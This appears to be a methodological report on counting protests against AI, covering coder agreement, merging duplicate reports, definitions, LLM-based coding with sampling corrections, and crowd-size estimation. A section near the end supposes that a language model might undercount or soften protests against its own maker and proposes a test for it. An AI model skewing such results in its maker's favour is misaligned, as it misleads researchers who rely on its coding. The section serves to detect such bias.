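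The archive record for the Dynamics of Collective Action data, from Olzak and colleagues, also lacks a figure for agreement between coders. The archive's staff checked for inconsistent and out-of-range codes. Those checks would catch an impossible date, but not a coder's misunderstanding of what the marchers wanted.

Ruggeri and colleagues found that poor coding could produce systematic errors and even biased conclusions, so coding errors may not average out over thousands of events. They used their own data on governance during United Nations peacekeeping missions. Two people coded all the reports for the Central African Republic and 93 percent of those for Angola, but only about a quarter of those for Burundi and the Democratic Republic of Congo.

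The invented case shows how this could happen with AI protests. Suppose the coders still agree on 80 events, but coder A is more lenient than coder B and is the only one to count 18 of the 20 disputed events as AI protests. A now counts 38 AI protests and B counts 22. Alpha is still 0.53, and kappa rises slightly, to 0.54. If B coded the reports from 2025 and A coded those from 2026, the dataset would show a 73 percent increase even if protest activity had not changed. Projects can prevent this by giving every coder reports from every year. They should also publish how often each coder classifies an event as an AI protest, because neither kappa nor alpha would reveal the problem.

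### Why agreement doesn't prove validity

Coders can also agree on the wrong answer. *Data Quality for Measuring Political Protest and Government Change* (2017) bases validity on whether the coding rules can withstand counterarguments. For example, if a project told its coders to label every protest outside a technology company an AI protest, they would agree almost perfectly but would wrongly count a picket over janitors' pay.

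The stated purpose of the Million Man March of 1995 was for Black men to repent and to care for their families and communities. Oliver and colleagues point out that many projects would not call such an event a protest, though it was arguably the most important event of the Black movement in the 1990s. Well-trained coders who applied such a project's definition of protest could all leave the march out.

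A test of agreement between coders cannot detect events that are missing from the sources they read. Two coders working from the index of the *New York Times* could agree on every entry and still miss some of the civil rights protests that *The Effect of New York Times Event Coding Techniques* (2016) found in the full stories.

### How merging reports changes the count

Agreement tests usually compare how coders read the same document, so they leave out the step at which coders merge reports. Merging is at least as error-prone as reading. The Dynamics of Collective Action dataset has separate rows for the day of the Million Man March and the day after, both with a crowd of 400,000, so adding up participants counts the march twice. Another row combines two marches to New York's City Hall that different groups held on the same day.

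These errors are easy to spot by reading the articles that the dataset cites. Smaller duplicates can be harder to recognize, because sources describe the same event differently and the project kept only one article for each event. The project recorded how many other articles there were but not which ones, as Oliver explains in *Creating Protest Event Databases* (2017).

For their data on Black protest, Oliver and colleagues merge reports of the same protest in a separate stage. Coders first read each article, highlight the text about every protest in it and describe what happened. Then they compare descriptions from different articles and decide which ones refer to the same protest. The results go into three linked tables: one of articles, one of events, and one with a row for every mention of an event in an article. Because coders keep the duplicates, anyone can check a merge later and undo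 it. The team needed this because a second review with better software found many mistakes, even though Oliver had already gone through every event in spreadsheets and thought the data were in good shape.

This structure also lets users choose what to count. All of these totals come from the same newswire articles:

| What a researcher counts | Total |
|---|---|
| Separate issues, such as one police killing | 440 |
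| Standalone gatherings on one day in one place | 716 |
| All gatherings on one day in one place, including nine that may not have happened | 1,011 |
| Articles | 1,210 |
| All events, including boycotts, petitions and vague references to "protests last month" | 1,346 |
| Mentions of an event in an article | 2,682 |

Counting each mention as an event doubles the number of events and gives far too much weight to famous ones. Only 1 percent of events, 14 in all, account for 17 percent of the mentions.

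The ratio of protests to articles varies between datasets. The Black protest data have slightly more events than articles, while DAIR's *Anti-racist protests* describes a dataset on American and Canadian universities in which researchers coded 16,069 campus newspaper articles and identified 5,553 protests. In the European project, about a third of the documents that coders read contained only events they already had from other documents. The number of news stories about protests against AI could therefore rise much faster or more slowly than the number of protests.

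Hertie School's *Trials and triangulations* presents Sebastian van Baalen's work on reports of election violence in Côte d'Ivoire and Kenya. He found that using different rules for merging reports could change the statistical relationships in the data as well as the descriptive results.

Coders need to take particular care with long protests and days of action. Oxus Society's *Mapping Patterns of Dissent in Eurasia* introduces a Central Asia tracker that counts each day of a continuing protest separately, as CCC does. Oliver and colleagues would instead record a ten-day camp at a data center site as one event and note the dates so that users could split it.

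Oliver and colleagues link the cities in a day of action, which gives users a similar choice. CCC used to mark such links with a shared code but stopped in December 2022 and removed the existing codes. It had also used these codes to pair protests with counterprotests, and mixing the two uses made those pairs hard to identify. To count a day of action against AI as a single event, users of CCC's data now have to find its rows by date and claim.

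### Applying the narrow and broad definitions

The narrow definition of AI protest covers only protests whose stated demand concerns AI itself. The broad definition adds protests over data centers, AI companies or AI at work. Coders need something more exact than this, because a single rally can fit several of these descriptions. The following rule would settle most cases:

1. Confirm that people gathered at a stated place and date. Leave out petitions, phone campaigns and events that organizers have only announced.
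2. Write down every demand that the organizers or participants stated. Don't infer a demand from the location or from what the group usually campaigns about.
3. Count the event under the narrow definition if the organizers asked a government or company to stop, limit or regulate how AI is developed, released or used in general.
4. Count it under the broad definition if it meets the narrow one, or if it was directed at a data center, a company on a fixed list of AI firms, or an employer's use of AI.

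An online roundup of AI-related protests, posted in July 2025, includes one held in London on June 30 against Google DeepMind. About 60 people took part, led by PauseAI, a group whose members want anything from stricter regulation to a complete halt in AI development. The protesters objected that the company had released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without keeping earlier promises about risk assessment. This meets the narrow definition because the demand concerned how a company releases AI.

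In Mexico City on July 13, voice actors called for regulation of AI voice cloning after a public agency used a dead colleague's voice without permission. They supported proposed rules that would require consent, credit and royalties. The protest meets the narrow definition under the coding rule because the actors wanted a law on AI, not a concession from one employer. It could be mistaken for a protest about AI at work because their jobs were at stake.

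The protests at offices of Palantir, a company that sells data and surveillance services to governments, are harder to classify. They meet only the broad definition, and only if Palantir is on the list of AI firms. Its customers include the Israeli military and the American immigration agency ICE. On June 26, police arrested six people at its New York offices during a protest organized by climate and immigrant rights groups. On July 14, Jewish Voice for Peace protested at its offices in Seattle, and other chapters and allied groups did the same in Denver, New York and Palo Alto.

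A day later, student groups in Pittsburgh protested against an energy summit at Carnegie Mellon University, where President Trump was speaking. The summit was about building AI data centers in Pennsylvania. Speakers at the protest criticized the environmental effects of data centers and said that the international AI race was taking priority over local concerns, while many signs opposed Trump or corporations in general. The protest meets the broad definition because it concerned data centers, but it doesn't meet the narrow one because the organizers' slogan called for stopping the summit.

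| Protest | Narrow | Broad |
|---|---|---|
| Palantir, New York, June 26 | 0 | 1 |
| Google DeepMind, London, June 30 | 1 | 1 |
| Voice actors, Mexico City, July 13 | 1 | 1 |
| Palantir, four cities, July 14 | 0 | 4 |
| Energy summit, Pittsburgh, July 15 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 8 |

The broad total is four times the narrow one, and small differences in the rule change both totals. If a researcher counts the July 14 protests as one event, the broad total drops to five. If Palantir isn't on the list of AI firms, it drops to three. The narrow total falls to one if the voice actors' protest counts as a dispute about work, and rises to three if a speaker's complaint about the AI race is enough to include Pittsburgh. None of these choices is obviously wrong, so a researcher has to make them before counting and publish them with the result.

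The roundup also includes a July 7 protest by the Sunrise Movement, a climate group, outside the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The protest was mainly about his support for a federal budget bill, with the energy use of AI data centers and the loss of jobs to AI as minor themes. It meets the broad definition if the list of AI firms also covers their executives. The list should specify whether it does. Another entry, a phone campaign against a proposed federal ban on state AI laws, was clearly about AI but counts under neither definition because it wasn't a gathering.

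### Recording every demand

Coders can record every stated demand and leave the choice between the two definitions to whoever analyzes the data. The simplest way is to add a table with one row per demand and link it to the events, much as Oliver and colleagues link articles to events. Each row would give the demand's wording, who expressed it (an organizer, a speaker or someone with a sign), whom it was aimed at, and the article or photograph it came from. Coders would then assign each demand one or more topics, such as AI development, AI at work, a data center, electricity prices or water.

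Suppose this table covers 100 rallies against data centers. At 15 of them the organizers also demand limits on AI, and at another 25 that demand appears only on a few participants' signs. The broad count is 100, and the narrow count is 15 if only the organizers' demands count or 40 if participants' signs also count. A researcher can get all three numbers in a few minutes without rereading an article. If the coders had only answered yes or no to "Is this an AI protest?", the table wouldn't show the reason for each answer, and they would have to code everything again to apply a new definition.

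CCC coders already copy out protesters' slogans, but they are also told to spell out connections to broader issues when these are evident in what protesters say. For example, a coder would add "for environmental protection" to the entry for a protest against an oil pipeline. For a protest against a data center, one coder might add "against AI" and another might not, and both would be following the instructions. Users can't always tell the coder's summary from the protesters' own words because both go in the same column, a problem that separate columns would fix.

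A demand may be missing only because the reporter left it out, so coders should note whether they worked from a photograph, a flyer or a long article, or from only two sentences in a news brief. Otherwise the narrow count could rise only because reporters had started asking people at data center rallies about AI. One check is to compare only events for which coders have the organizers' own flyer or announcement, since its wording doesn't depend on a reporter.

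Researchers should test the rule before using it on thousands of reports. The textbook chapter *Achieving Reliability* recommends that two people code the same material, examine their disagreements, revise the coding scheme and repeat until agreement is high enough. Each round needs new reports, because coders who have just discussed a set of cases will agree on them whether or not the rule has improved. The sample should include plenty of borderline events like the ones at Palantir. Researchers should also calculate alpha separately for each topic, because coders might agree easily on which rallies concerned a data center but poorly on which also made a demand about AI.

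Oliver and colleagues report that even lead researchers can still disagree about an ambiguous event after an hour's discussion. For these events, a project can keep both coders' answers and publish a range. In the invented case of 100 events, both coders called 20 of them AI protests and at least one coder did so for 40, so the range would be 20 to 40. Each coder working alone would have reported 30.

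## How accurate automated coding is

Two people ran Count Love, which recorded American protests from 2017 to 2021. Their software searched 3,410 news sources every night, and on the busiest night the pair reviewed 1,296 articles. Coders who spend an hour discussing an ambiguous protest can't work at that scale without software. It can collect articles, pick out those about protest, extract the details and merge duplicates, but it makes errors at every step.

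### Errors at each step

According to *Counting Protests in News Articles* (Leung and Perkins, 2021), Count Love collected articles with a program that followed links whose titles contained "march", "demonstration", "rally" or "protest". It would have missed a story headlined "Residents pack zoning hearing", even if the story described a rally outside. Of the 138,826 articles collected, only 72,083 described a protest. The rest were about canceled protests, sports, stock market rallies and other topics.

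To measure how much keyword lists miss, researchers need articles that were not selected by keyword. In *Cross-context News Corpus for Protest Events related Knowledge Base Construction*, Hürriyetoğlu, Yörük and colleagues (2020) labeled random samples of news articles and tested four keyword lists from earlier projects on them. At best, the lists reached a precision of 0.68 and a recall of 0.80, so even the list with the highest recall missed a fifth of the protest articles. Keywords might miss a report on a teachers' strike that says only that classrooms were empty. General lists also leave out local terms such as "bandh", which Indian newspapers use for a general shutdown.

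Next, a classifier screens the articles by scoring how likely each one is to describe a protest. Leung and Perkins let people judge the lowest-scoring articles by title alone, and set the cutoff so that less than 1.7 percent of protest articles would fall into that group. A higher cutoff saves more reading but misses more protests.

Extraction can go wrong even when the article is clear to a person. Leung and Perkins give the example of teachers who rallied last year and will rally again this year. A program that uses the article's publication date as the protest date would misdate both rallies. Mistakes about the demand matter most for measuring AI protest, because an AI protest coded with the wrong demand is left out of the count, as if it had never been found.

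Merging articles about the same event is easy when newspapers print the same wire story, since software can recognize nearly identical text. Count Love's staff had to match separately written stories about the same rally by hand. Language models can help, but *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants* (2025) reports that when a model grouped articles by event, only 203 of 371 groups exactly matched the experts'. Some projects don't merge articles at all. *Using LLMs to create analytical datasets* (2025) describes using GPT-4o mini to turn 235,000 scanned Colombian newspaper articles into data on violence, with one row per article.

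Errors add up across the steps, even when no single step looks especially bad. Suppose the search finds 80 percent of the reported protests against AI, screening keeps 95 percent of those, and the software codes the demand correctly for 85 percent of the rest. The dataset will then contain about 65 percent of the reported protests with the correct demand (0.80 × 0.95 × 0.85).

### Classifiers trained on hand-coded articles

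Until a few years ago, researchers had to train a classifier on articles that people had already coded. *Automated Coding of Protest Event Data* (Hanna, 2016) presents one such system, MPEDS. Five to eight coders at a time spent almost two years labeling about 20,000 articles. The software used these labels to learn which words and word pairs were typical of protest stories. It converted all text to lowercase, so it treated the month of March and a protest march as the same word.

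| What MPEDS had to identify | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Protest articles from the Associated Press | 0.51 | 0.88 |
| Protest articles in the *New York Times* | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Protest articles in the *Omaha World-Herald* | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Rallies and demonstrations | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| Marches | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Labor issues | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Environmental issues | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| Human and civil rights issues | 0.52 | 0.27 |
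| Private or business targets | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Names of movement organizations | 0.72 | 0.49 |

The system missed more than half of the protest articles in the Omaha paper. This is a serious weakness for a study of data centers, because much of the coverage is local. The system also misclassified many marches as rallies. It had no category for technology, and adding one would have required people to label more articles.

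Some of the apparent errors were mistakes by the human coders. Hanna trained one version on articles from the Dynamics of Collective Action project, and its precision was only 0.33. Hanna then reread about 50 of the articles that this version had supposedly flagged by mistake. By the project's rules, 31 of them belonged in the dataset, but its coders had missed them. If the same proportion of all the supposed mistakes belonged in the dataset, the real precision was about 0.75.

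Other researchers of the period were cautious about full automation. In 2016 Wang, Kennedy and colleagues compared GDELT, a similar system called ICEWS, and human-coded events. Hürriyetoğlu and colleagues cite their study among those that found serious limitations in automatic protest data. Leung and Perkins kept a person in charge of every entry because their classifiers' precision and recall were too low.

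Hürriyetoğlu and colleagues were concerned that a classifier might work well only on the newspapers it was trained on, so they took articles from India, China and South Africa. Developers could then train a system on one country's articles and test it on another's. Two people coded every article and a supervisor settled disagreements, but the team still corrected about 10 percent of the labels after later checks.

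### Tests of large language models

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can follow a codebook written in ordinary language, so researchers no longer need thousands of labeled articles to start. Most published tests on protest and conflict data used small or old models, so their scores are a poor guide to what the best current models can do.

In *The Risks of Using Large Language Models for Text Annotation*, Lin and Zhang (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, code articles that the Dynamics of Collective Action project had already coded. The model agreed with the project's coders 84 percent of the time on whether police were present, but only 50 percent of the time on crowd size, which had six categories. Agreement on protest activities was 55 percent, even though an answer could list extra activities and still count as correct if it included all of the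 coders' activities. Part of this disagreement is probably due to errors in the human coding, like those Hanna found.

Lin and Zhang also asked the model the same questions about 200 articles 25 times, without changing the prompt or the settings. On a scale where 1 means perfect consistency, the answers scored 0.93 for police presence and 0.52 for crowd size. When they changed the prompt to tell the model to reason step by step, its accuracy on activities dropped from 55 to 41 percent.

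Smaller models often rely on a category's name and ignore its definition. *Codebook LLMs* (2024) reports how well two such models chose an event type, such as rally, march or demonstration, for events in data from the Crowd Counting Consortium (CCC). The better one reached an F1 score of 0.65 (F1 combines precision and recall in one number, and 1 is perfect). In one case it chose "rally" because the word was in the first sentence, although the event fit CCC's definition of a demonstration. The researchers also examined 50 cases by hand and judged CCC's own label to be wrong in 10 percent of them.

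A better codebook helps, but it doesn't guarantee that a model will follow the rules. In *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026), four small models sorted political events into 15 categories. The rules depend on whether something has happened. An announced hunger strike is a threat, one that has begun is a protest, and ending it counts as yielding. The models' average F1 was 0.46 with only the category names and 0.63 with full definitions and examples. An older system with a hand-built decision tree did better than any of them, at 0.82. When the researchers reversed the order of the codebook entries, 21 percent of the models' answers changed.

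*Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (Muki and Owolabi, 2026) reports the most encouraging result for counting protests. It tested small models on ACLED events from Nigeria and Cameroon. Four general-purpose models put 62 to 79 percent of events in the right category, and two models trained further on ACLED data got at least 94 percent right. All of them identified protests almost perfectly. But the models read ACLED's own notes, for which a researcher had already found each event and summarized it in a few clear sentences. Such notes are much easier to classify than a long news story about zoning that mentions a rally at the end.

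Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, used a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, to sort reports of political violence in Pakistan into twelve types. The model did worst on the catch-all category "Other", with an F1 of 0.40. For government attacks on civilians, precision was 0.85 but recall was only 0.46. Tai and Li read some of the disputed cases to find out whether the error came from the model, the codebook or the human label.

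Trained coders using a codebook on how politicians claim credit reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78, but other people who had only the written codebook reached about 0.43. The original team had apparently agreed on conventions that nobody wrote down. A model would have the same difficulty with CCC's data, because it has no access to the staff's conventions for when to add "against AI" to a data center protest.

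Of these tests, *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) used the strongest models. Three doctoral students and 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, coded 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. In the seven studies where the students agreed most, their average alpha with each other was 0.61, and every model except the oldest had an alpha between 0.47 and 0.64 with the students. The students had no training in the codebooks, so a well-trained team might have done better. None of the 14 studies was about protest, but simple yes-or-no questions about protest articles shouldn't be harder to code than some of the topics tested, such as moral rhetoric.

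Nakamura and colleagues found that models and people had trouble with the same texts. When the models agreed about a text, pairs of outside experts gave the same answer 93 percent of the time. For the texts that divided the models most, the figure fell to 60 percent. Rewriting one unclear codebook raised agreement among the students from an alpha of 0.27 to 0.64 and brought several models up to a similar level.

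Scores on well-known data may also be too high because the models' training data might include public test material, a risk that *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (2026) describes. A fair test of coding protests against AI would use new articles that coders labeled after the model's training ended.

### What better models can't fix

Some of the old limits on automated coding have largely gone. A project can now have a model read every article in a local newspaper instead of searching for "protest" and "rally", so it can find events such as residents packing a zoning hearing and rallying outside. Researchers can add a question about AI to the codebook in an afternoon and apply it to both old and new articles.

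The model still depends on what reporters wrote. If an article gives no reason for a rally, the model should code the demand as unknown, because guessing makes the data worse. Lin and Zhang found that the small model Llama 3 sometimes guessed. Asked whether police were present when the white supremacist David Duke was sworn in as a Louisiana legislator, it answered yes because police would be likely at such a controversial event, even though the article didn't mention any.

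No coder, human or machine, can find a protest that no source reported. An error-free coder reading Madison's two newspapers would still have found only 46 percent of the protests in the police records.

Changes in the model can also look like changes in protest. If a project switches in January 2026 to a new version that recognizes more AI demands, the count will jump that month. Companies also withdraw old models, as Lin and Zhang point out, and after that nobody can repeat the original coding. Researchers can avoid false jumps by keeping a copy of an open model or by running each new version on all the earlier years.

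### Correcting the count with random samples

Researchers can use an imperfect model if they know how often it is wrong. Halterman and Keith (2025), in *What is a protest anyway?*, recommend hand-coding a random sample of the articles and using it to correct the model's total. Suppose a model flags 4.0 percent of all articles as being about protests against AI. In a random sample of 1,000, it flags 41 and people find 37, so it overstates the share by 0.4 percentage points. The corrected share is 3.6 percent.

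In a hypothetical example, an analyst spends two weeks writing a definition, one day coding by hand and $10 running the model on the whole collection. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) presents a related method that uses the model's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no answers, and applies it to 4,271 CCC events to estimate how event types differed by year and region.

AI protests are rare in the news, so most articles in a simple random sample will be irrelevant. It is more efficient to sample separately from the articles that the model accepted and those it rejected. In this invented case, the model has screened 100,000 articles:

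| | Articles | Checked by people | AI protests found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the model | 4,000 | 400 | 320 (80%) | 3,200 |
| Rejected by the model | 96,000 | 2,000 | 10 (0.5%) | 480 |

The formula is

N = A × p + R × q

where A and R are the numbers of accepted and rejected articles, and p and q are the shares of each that turn out to be about AI protests. The corrected total is 3,680 articles. The model's precision is 80 percent and its recall is 3,200 out of 3,680, or 87 percent. By the usual approximation, the true total is between about 3,340 and 4,020.

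Most of the uncertainty comes from the rejected articles. Even if people had found no protests among the 2,000 they checked, the model could still have missed about 140 in the full 96,000. Projects often skip checking rejected articles. *LEMONADE* (2025) reports that ACLED's staff checked 1,265 randomly chosen events and found errors in fewer than 1 percent of the individual entries. That is an impressive result for precision, but the check doesn't measure recall, because it covered only events already in the dataset.

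Researchers need to repeat the check for every year, even if the model never changes. Suppose an earlier year also had 100,000 articles but only 368 about AI protests, a tenth as many. With the same error rates, the model would accept about 320 of those and about 830 irrelevant ones, or 1,150 in all. Accepted articles would then rise 3.5-fold while the true number rose tenfold. The number of false alarms hardly changes from year to year, so they make up most of the count when protest is rare and hide much of the growth.

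These totals count articles, so estimating the number of protests requires a further check. Suppose the accepted articles produce 2,000 rows after merging. People check 300 of them and find that 60 aren't AI protests and another 36 belong to protests that have two rows each. Counting each of those 36 as half a protest leaves 222, or 74 percent of the 300, so the 2,000 rows represent about 1,480 protests.

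Some protests are missing because the model rejected every article about them. Suppose people check a sample of the rejected articles and find 10 that are relevant, 4 of which describe protests that aren't in the dataset. Each article in the sample represents 48 rejected articles, so about 190 protests are missing if each had only one article. The corrected total is about 1,670. Because the estimate of 190 is based on four articles, the true number could be from about 50 to 490. To narrow that range, researchers can group the rejected articles by the model's score and read more of those that scored just below the cutoff.

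The people who check the samples shouldn't see the model's answers. *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants* cites earlier work showing that coders rely too much on a model's suggestions. A second model is not a good substitute for human checkers, because models that share a mistake will confirm each other's errors. In *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a study of instructions for programming software, three Claude models agreed with one another (kappa 0.67 to 0.80) much more than with human coders (0.46 to 0.52).

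Disagreement between models is more useful, because it identifies articles worth a closer look. Nakamura and colleagues suggest using these articles to improve the codebook. Researchers still need the random sample to correct the total, because the error rate in these unusually hard articles would be far higher than in the rest.

The correction also works only if the codebook's definition is complete. Halterman and Keith simulated a codebook that didn't specify whether violent events counted as protests. Their results stayed biased no matter how accurate the model was, because the human coders used the same incomplete rule. If a codebook for AI protest doesn't specify whether Palantir is an AI company, checking more articles won't resolve the ambiguity.

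### Protests against the model's own maker

Protesters have targeted Google DeepMind and the head of OpenAI, and researchers may well use Google's or OpenAI's models to code those protests. A model might be less likely to count a protest against its own maker, or might describe the protesters' demand more mildly.

Muki and Owolabi's work on armed conflict gives some reason to check whether the actor or the wording affects how models code an event. In Nigeria, even the models trained on ACLED data labeled violence by the state as legitimate more often than similar violence by other groups. Adding hostile wording changed up to 67 percent of the general-purpose models' answers in Cameroon and 34 percent in Nigeria. But these were small models classifying violence by soldiers and rebels, so the results may not carry over to large models that code protests against companies.

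Researchers could adapt the method of changing the actors in a report while leaving the rest alone. They could write two versions of 200 reports of protests against AI companies, one naming Google and the other naming OpenAI, and have both companies' models code every version. Some differences would be legitimate, since a protest against Google could be about its other businesses. But suppose Google's model accepts 92 percent of the OpenAI versions and only 85 percent of the Google versions, while OpenAI's model accepts 92 percent of both. That gap would suggest that Google's model codes reports about its own maker differently. Until researchers have run such a test on the model they plan to use, the safest course is to have people check a separate random sample of articles about its maker.

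## How crowd sizes are estimated

A rally of forty people and a march of 400,000 each take up one row in a protest dataset, so counting events and counting participants can give different answers about which of two protests was bigger. On March 14, 2018, between 1.1 and 1.7 million American students walked out of class over gun violence, at about 4,470 places. Ten days later, the March for Our Lives drew between 1.3 and 2.2 million people on the same issue, at just over 700 places. Researchers from the Crowd Counting Consortium (CCC) give these figures in Waging Nonviolence (2025). The walkouts had more than six times as many events, but the marches probably had more participants.

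### Events or participants

*Size Matters* (Biggs 2015) argues that researchers should count participants, because most of them attend a few huge events. In the police records of Washington demonstrations that McCarthy and colleagues used, the median crowd was about two dozen people. The 1 percent of demonstrations with more than 10,000 people accounted for 69 percent of all demonstrators.

These differences don't average out over a year. For American demonstrations from 1960 to 1995, the correlation between the yearly number of events and the yearly number of participants was only 0.10, where 1 would mean they always rose and fell together and 0 would mean they were unrelated. The number of demonstrations peaked in the mid-1960s, while participation peaked in 1982.

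As in Madison, counting participants also makes unreported small protests less of a problem. Biggs could trace the yearly ups and downs in the number of British strikers using only the 0.4 percent of strikes that involved at least 10,000 workers. How coders divide up events matters less too. If a newspaper reports that 100,000 people joined "scores" of parades, the total rises by 100,000 whether the coder enters one row or sixty. But an error in a single large event can badly distort the total. Biggs found one duplicate row that raised its year's participant count by 55 percent.

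Small events are worth keeping in the data because they show where a movement has spread. In the Ash Center's *The Resistance Reaches into Trump Country*, CCC's researchers report that the share of American counties with at least one protest reached nearly 38 percent in June 2025. The next month, a protest in Harlan, Kentucky, drew 20 to 30 people, which is negligible in a national total but was more than 1 percent of the town. Size relative to the local population also matters in protests over data centers, because forty angry constituents may worry a county board more than thousands of marchers in a distant city.

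Biggs's advice to concentrate on the largest events is also hard to apply to protest against AI. The London march of February 28, 2026, which its organizers called the largest protest ever to focus on AI, drew a few hundred people. That is still large for a protest. According to NSPE's *Event Characteristics*, half of American protests have 15 people or fewer, the average is 61, and only about 3 percent have more than 300. A study of AI protest needs to count participants to measure turnout, and the towns or counties where protests occur to measure how far they have spread.

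### Ways to count a crowd

The standard method multiplies the area that a crowd covers by its density:

N = A × d

where A is the area, d the number of people per unit of area, and N the size of the crowd. Suppose protesters fill 150 feet of a street that is 40 feet wide, or 6,000 square feet. By a common rule of thumb, people in a loose crowd take up about 10 square feet each, and people in a tightly packed one about 4.5. The street would then hold 600 people or about 1,330, so a wrong guess about density can more than double the estimate. The method also misses anyone who left before the observer measured the crowd or arrived afterwards.

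For a march, observers can stand at a fixed point and count how many people pass per minute. If 50 people a minute pass for six minutes, the count is 300. This misses people who join farther along, so Biggs notes that a second observation point helps bound the error. If 250 people pass the second point, the march had at least 300 participants, and at most 550 if none of the 250 had passed the first. Observers can narrow this range by asking a sample of people at the second point where they joined. If 80 percent had passed the first point, then 50 people joined later and the total is 350.

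Software can count people in aerial and other photographs, but its errors depend on how dense the crowd is. Perko found in *Transferable Crowd Counting and Localization* that programs tended to count too many people in sparse and medium crowds and too few in dense ones. Rallies outside county offices are usually sparse, so such programs would probably overestimate their size. For one photograph of 177 people, three programs gave estimates of 178, 673 and 780. Counting a crowd that small by hand would be more accurate than using either of the last two programs.

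Companies that collect phone location data can estimate crowds across a whole city by counting the phones they track in an area and scaling up. For the Women's March of 2017, newspaper estimates agreed well with phone data about which places had larger crowds, though the newspaper estimates could still have been too high or too low everywhere by the same proportion. Phone data are little use for small rallies, because a company that tracks 3 percent of the population will find only about one phone in a crowd of forty.

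Most published figures are guesses by police, reporters or organizers rather than results of these methods. Biggs warns that organizers naturally exaggerate, while police and reporters are usually unsympathetic. News outlets can pick the estimate that suits their view of the cause. Organizers of the Million Man March in 1995 claimed a million participants, but the U.S. Park Police calculated 400,000 from the area and density of the crowd. After the resulting dispute, Congress barred federal police forces from estimating crowds.

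The gap isn't always so wide. Organizers of the "No Kings" protests against President Trump on October 18, 2025, reported 7 million participants nationwide. Morris (2025), in *Second "No Kings Day" protests the largest single-day political protest ever*, estimated 5.0 million, with an upper bound of 6.5 million. Morris had to predict turnout at places without records. An earlier version, which prorevnews' *No Kings count* (2025) reposted, had an upper bound of 8.2 million. New reports lowered that bound but barely changed the central estimate.

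The *Crowd Size Estimation Guidance* from Women's March SD, a protest organizer, tells volunteers to give a range, name the method and choose a low figure if unsure. Following this advice makes a single estimate more credible, but if a group that used to exaggerate adopted it, the group's estimates could show a false decline in turnout. Abandoning the advice could create false growth.

### How CCC turns words into numbers

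CCC mostly collects other people's estimates. Under the 2021 to 2024 guidelines, coders copy the words sources use to describe the crowd, then enter the lowest and highest estimates in separate columns. They leave out predictions of turnout. If no source describes the crowd, they may estimate its size from a photograph or video, unless the event was very large.

Coders replace vague words with the smallest number that fits. "Dozens" becomes 24, "hundreds" 200, "thousands" 2,000 and "a few hundred" 300. Other projects use different numbers. Biggs describes a European dataset that converts "hundreds" to 300 and another researcher who used 500, so the same newspaper sentence can lead to a crowd estimate two and a half times as large in one dataset as in another.

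To get a single figure, CCC takes the midpoint of the lowest and highest estimates. The Ash Center's *The Real Numbers* (2024) gives the example of a campaign rally described as "thousands", "tens of thousands" and "about 30,000". The lowest value is 2,000 and the highest 30,000, so the midpoint is 16,000. CCC staff ignore Donald Trump's claims about his own rallies because he often grossly exaggerates their size, but they accepted the Harris campaign's figures in 2024 because these matched what other observers reported. Researchers could also check whether figures from groups that organize protests against AI match other observers' reports.

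The gap between the low and high figures shows only how much the sources disagree. If one reporter guesses 300 and nobody else gives a number, CCC enters 300 as both the low and the high figure. That entry then looks more precise than one based on five conflicting estimates, even though the crowd with five estimates may be much better documented.

### What missing sizes do to a total

The Crowd Counting Consortium (CCC) has a crowd size for only about 30 percent of the events on its dashboard. It warns that larger and more widely covered gatherings are far more likely to have an estimate, so the events with estimates are not a random sample. The dashboard's participant total includes only those events, which in effect counts every other event as zero.

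Suppose that 100 rallies against data centers took place and the dataset has sizes for 30 of them:

| | Rallies | Average crowd | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size recorded | 30 | 200 | 6,000 |
| Size missing | 70 | 25 | 1,750 |
| All rallies | 100 | 78 | 7,750 |

The recorded total of 6,000 is 23 percent too low. If a researcher tries to correct it by assuming that the other 70 rallies also drew about 200 people each, the total becomes 20,000, more than two and a half times the true number.

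If coders then find sizes for another 35 of the small rallies, the total rises by only 15 percent, to 6,875, but the average recorded crowd drops from 200 to 106. Anyone who followed the average would conclude that the rallies had shrunk by nearly half. The total is less sensitive to missing small crowds, as Biggs's argument implies, but missing one large crowd can distort it badly. If nobody had estimated the size of a march of 2,000 among the 30, the recorded total would have been 4,000 instead of 6,000.

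The share of events with a recorded size also varies from day to day. For the "No Kings" protests of June 14, 2025, CCC had sizes for 82 percent of events, and almost all the missing ones were in small towns. The total for a famous day of action will therefore be nearly complete, while the total for an ordinary week may come from a minority of its events. Even one of the best-known totals, the estimate of 3,234,343 participants quoted in Pacific Standard's *Was the Women's March the Largest Mass Protest in American History?*, comes from a list in which some marches had no size.

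Researchers should report the share of events with a known size alongside any total. They can also estimate missing sizes from similar protests, such as other small-town rallies reported by only one local source, and show how the total changes under low and high assumptions.

### The London march of February 28, 2026

Published figures for the London march range from 100 people to "thousands". Protesters walked from OpenAI's office through the King's Cross area to the offices of Meta and Google, and some then went on to an assembly to discuss their fears about AI.

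PauseAI (2026), one of the two main organizers, said in a press release that day that more than 300 people had marched. MIT Technology Review put the crowd at a couple of hundred. An attendee, sayyesdono, wrote of "a few hundred people" in *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts*.

The figure of 500 came from Pull the Plug, the other main organizer. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* gives it as the group's total for the entire day, including the assembly, and reports an estimated 300 people at the peak. A few days after the march, Intelligibberish's *Anti-AI Protest Movement Grows* (2026) reported that up to 500 protesters had "marched", which is a different claim. The assembly can't easily account for the extra 200 people, because it came at the end of the march and most of those there had presumably marched. The total could still be right if many people came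 for only part of the day.

The lowest number, 100 activists, is for a warm-up rally before the march and comes from *My lesson in misery from an anti-AI march* (Evans, 2026), a hostile column in the *Spectator*. Evans gives no date, but the route and speakers match those of this march. More people may have joined before it set off or along the way.

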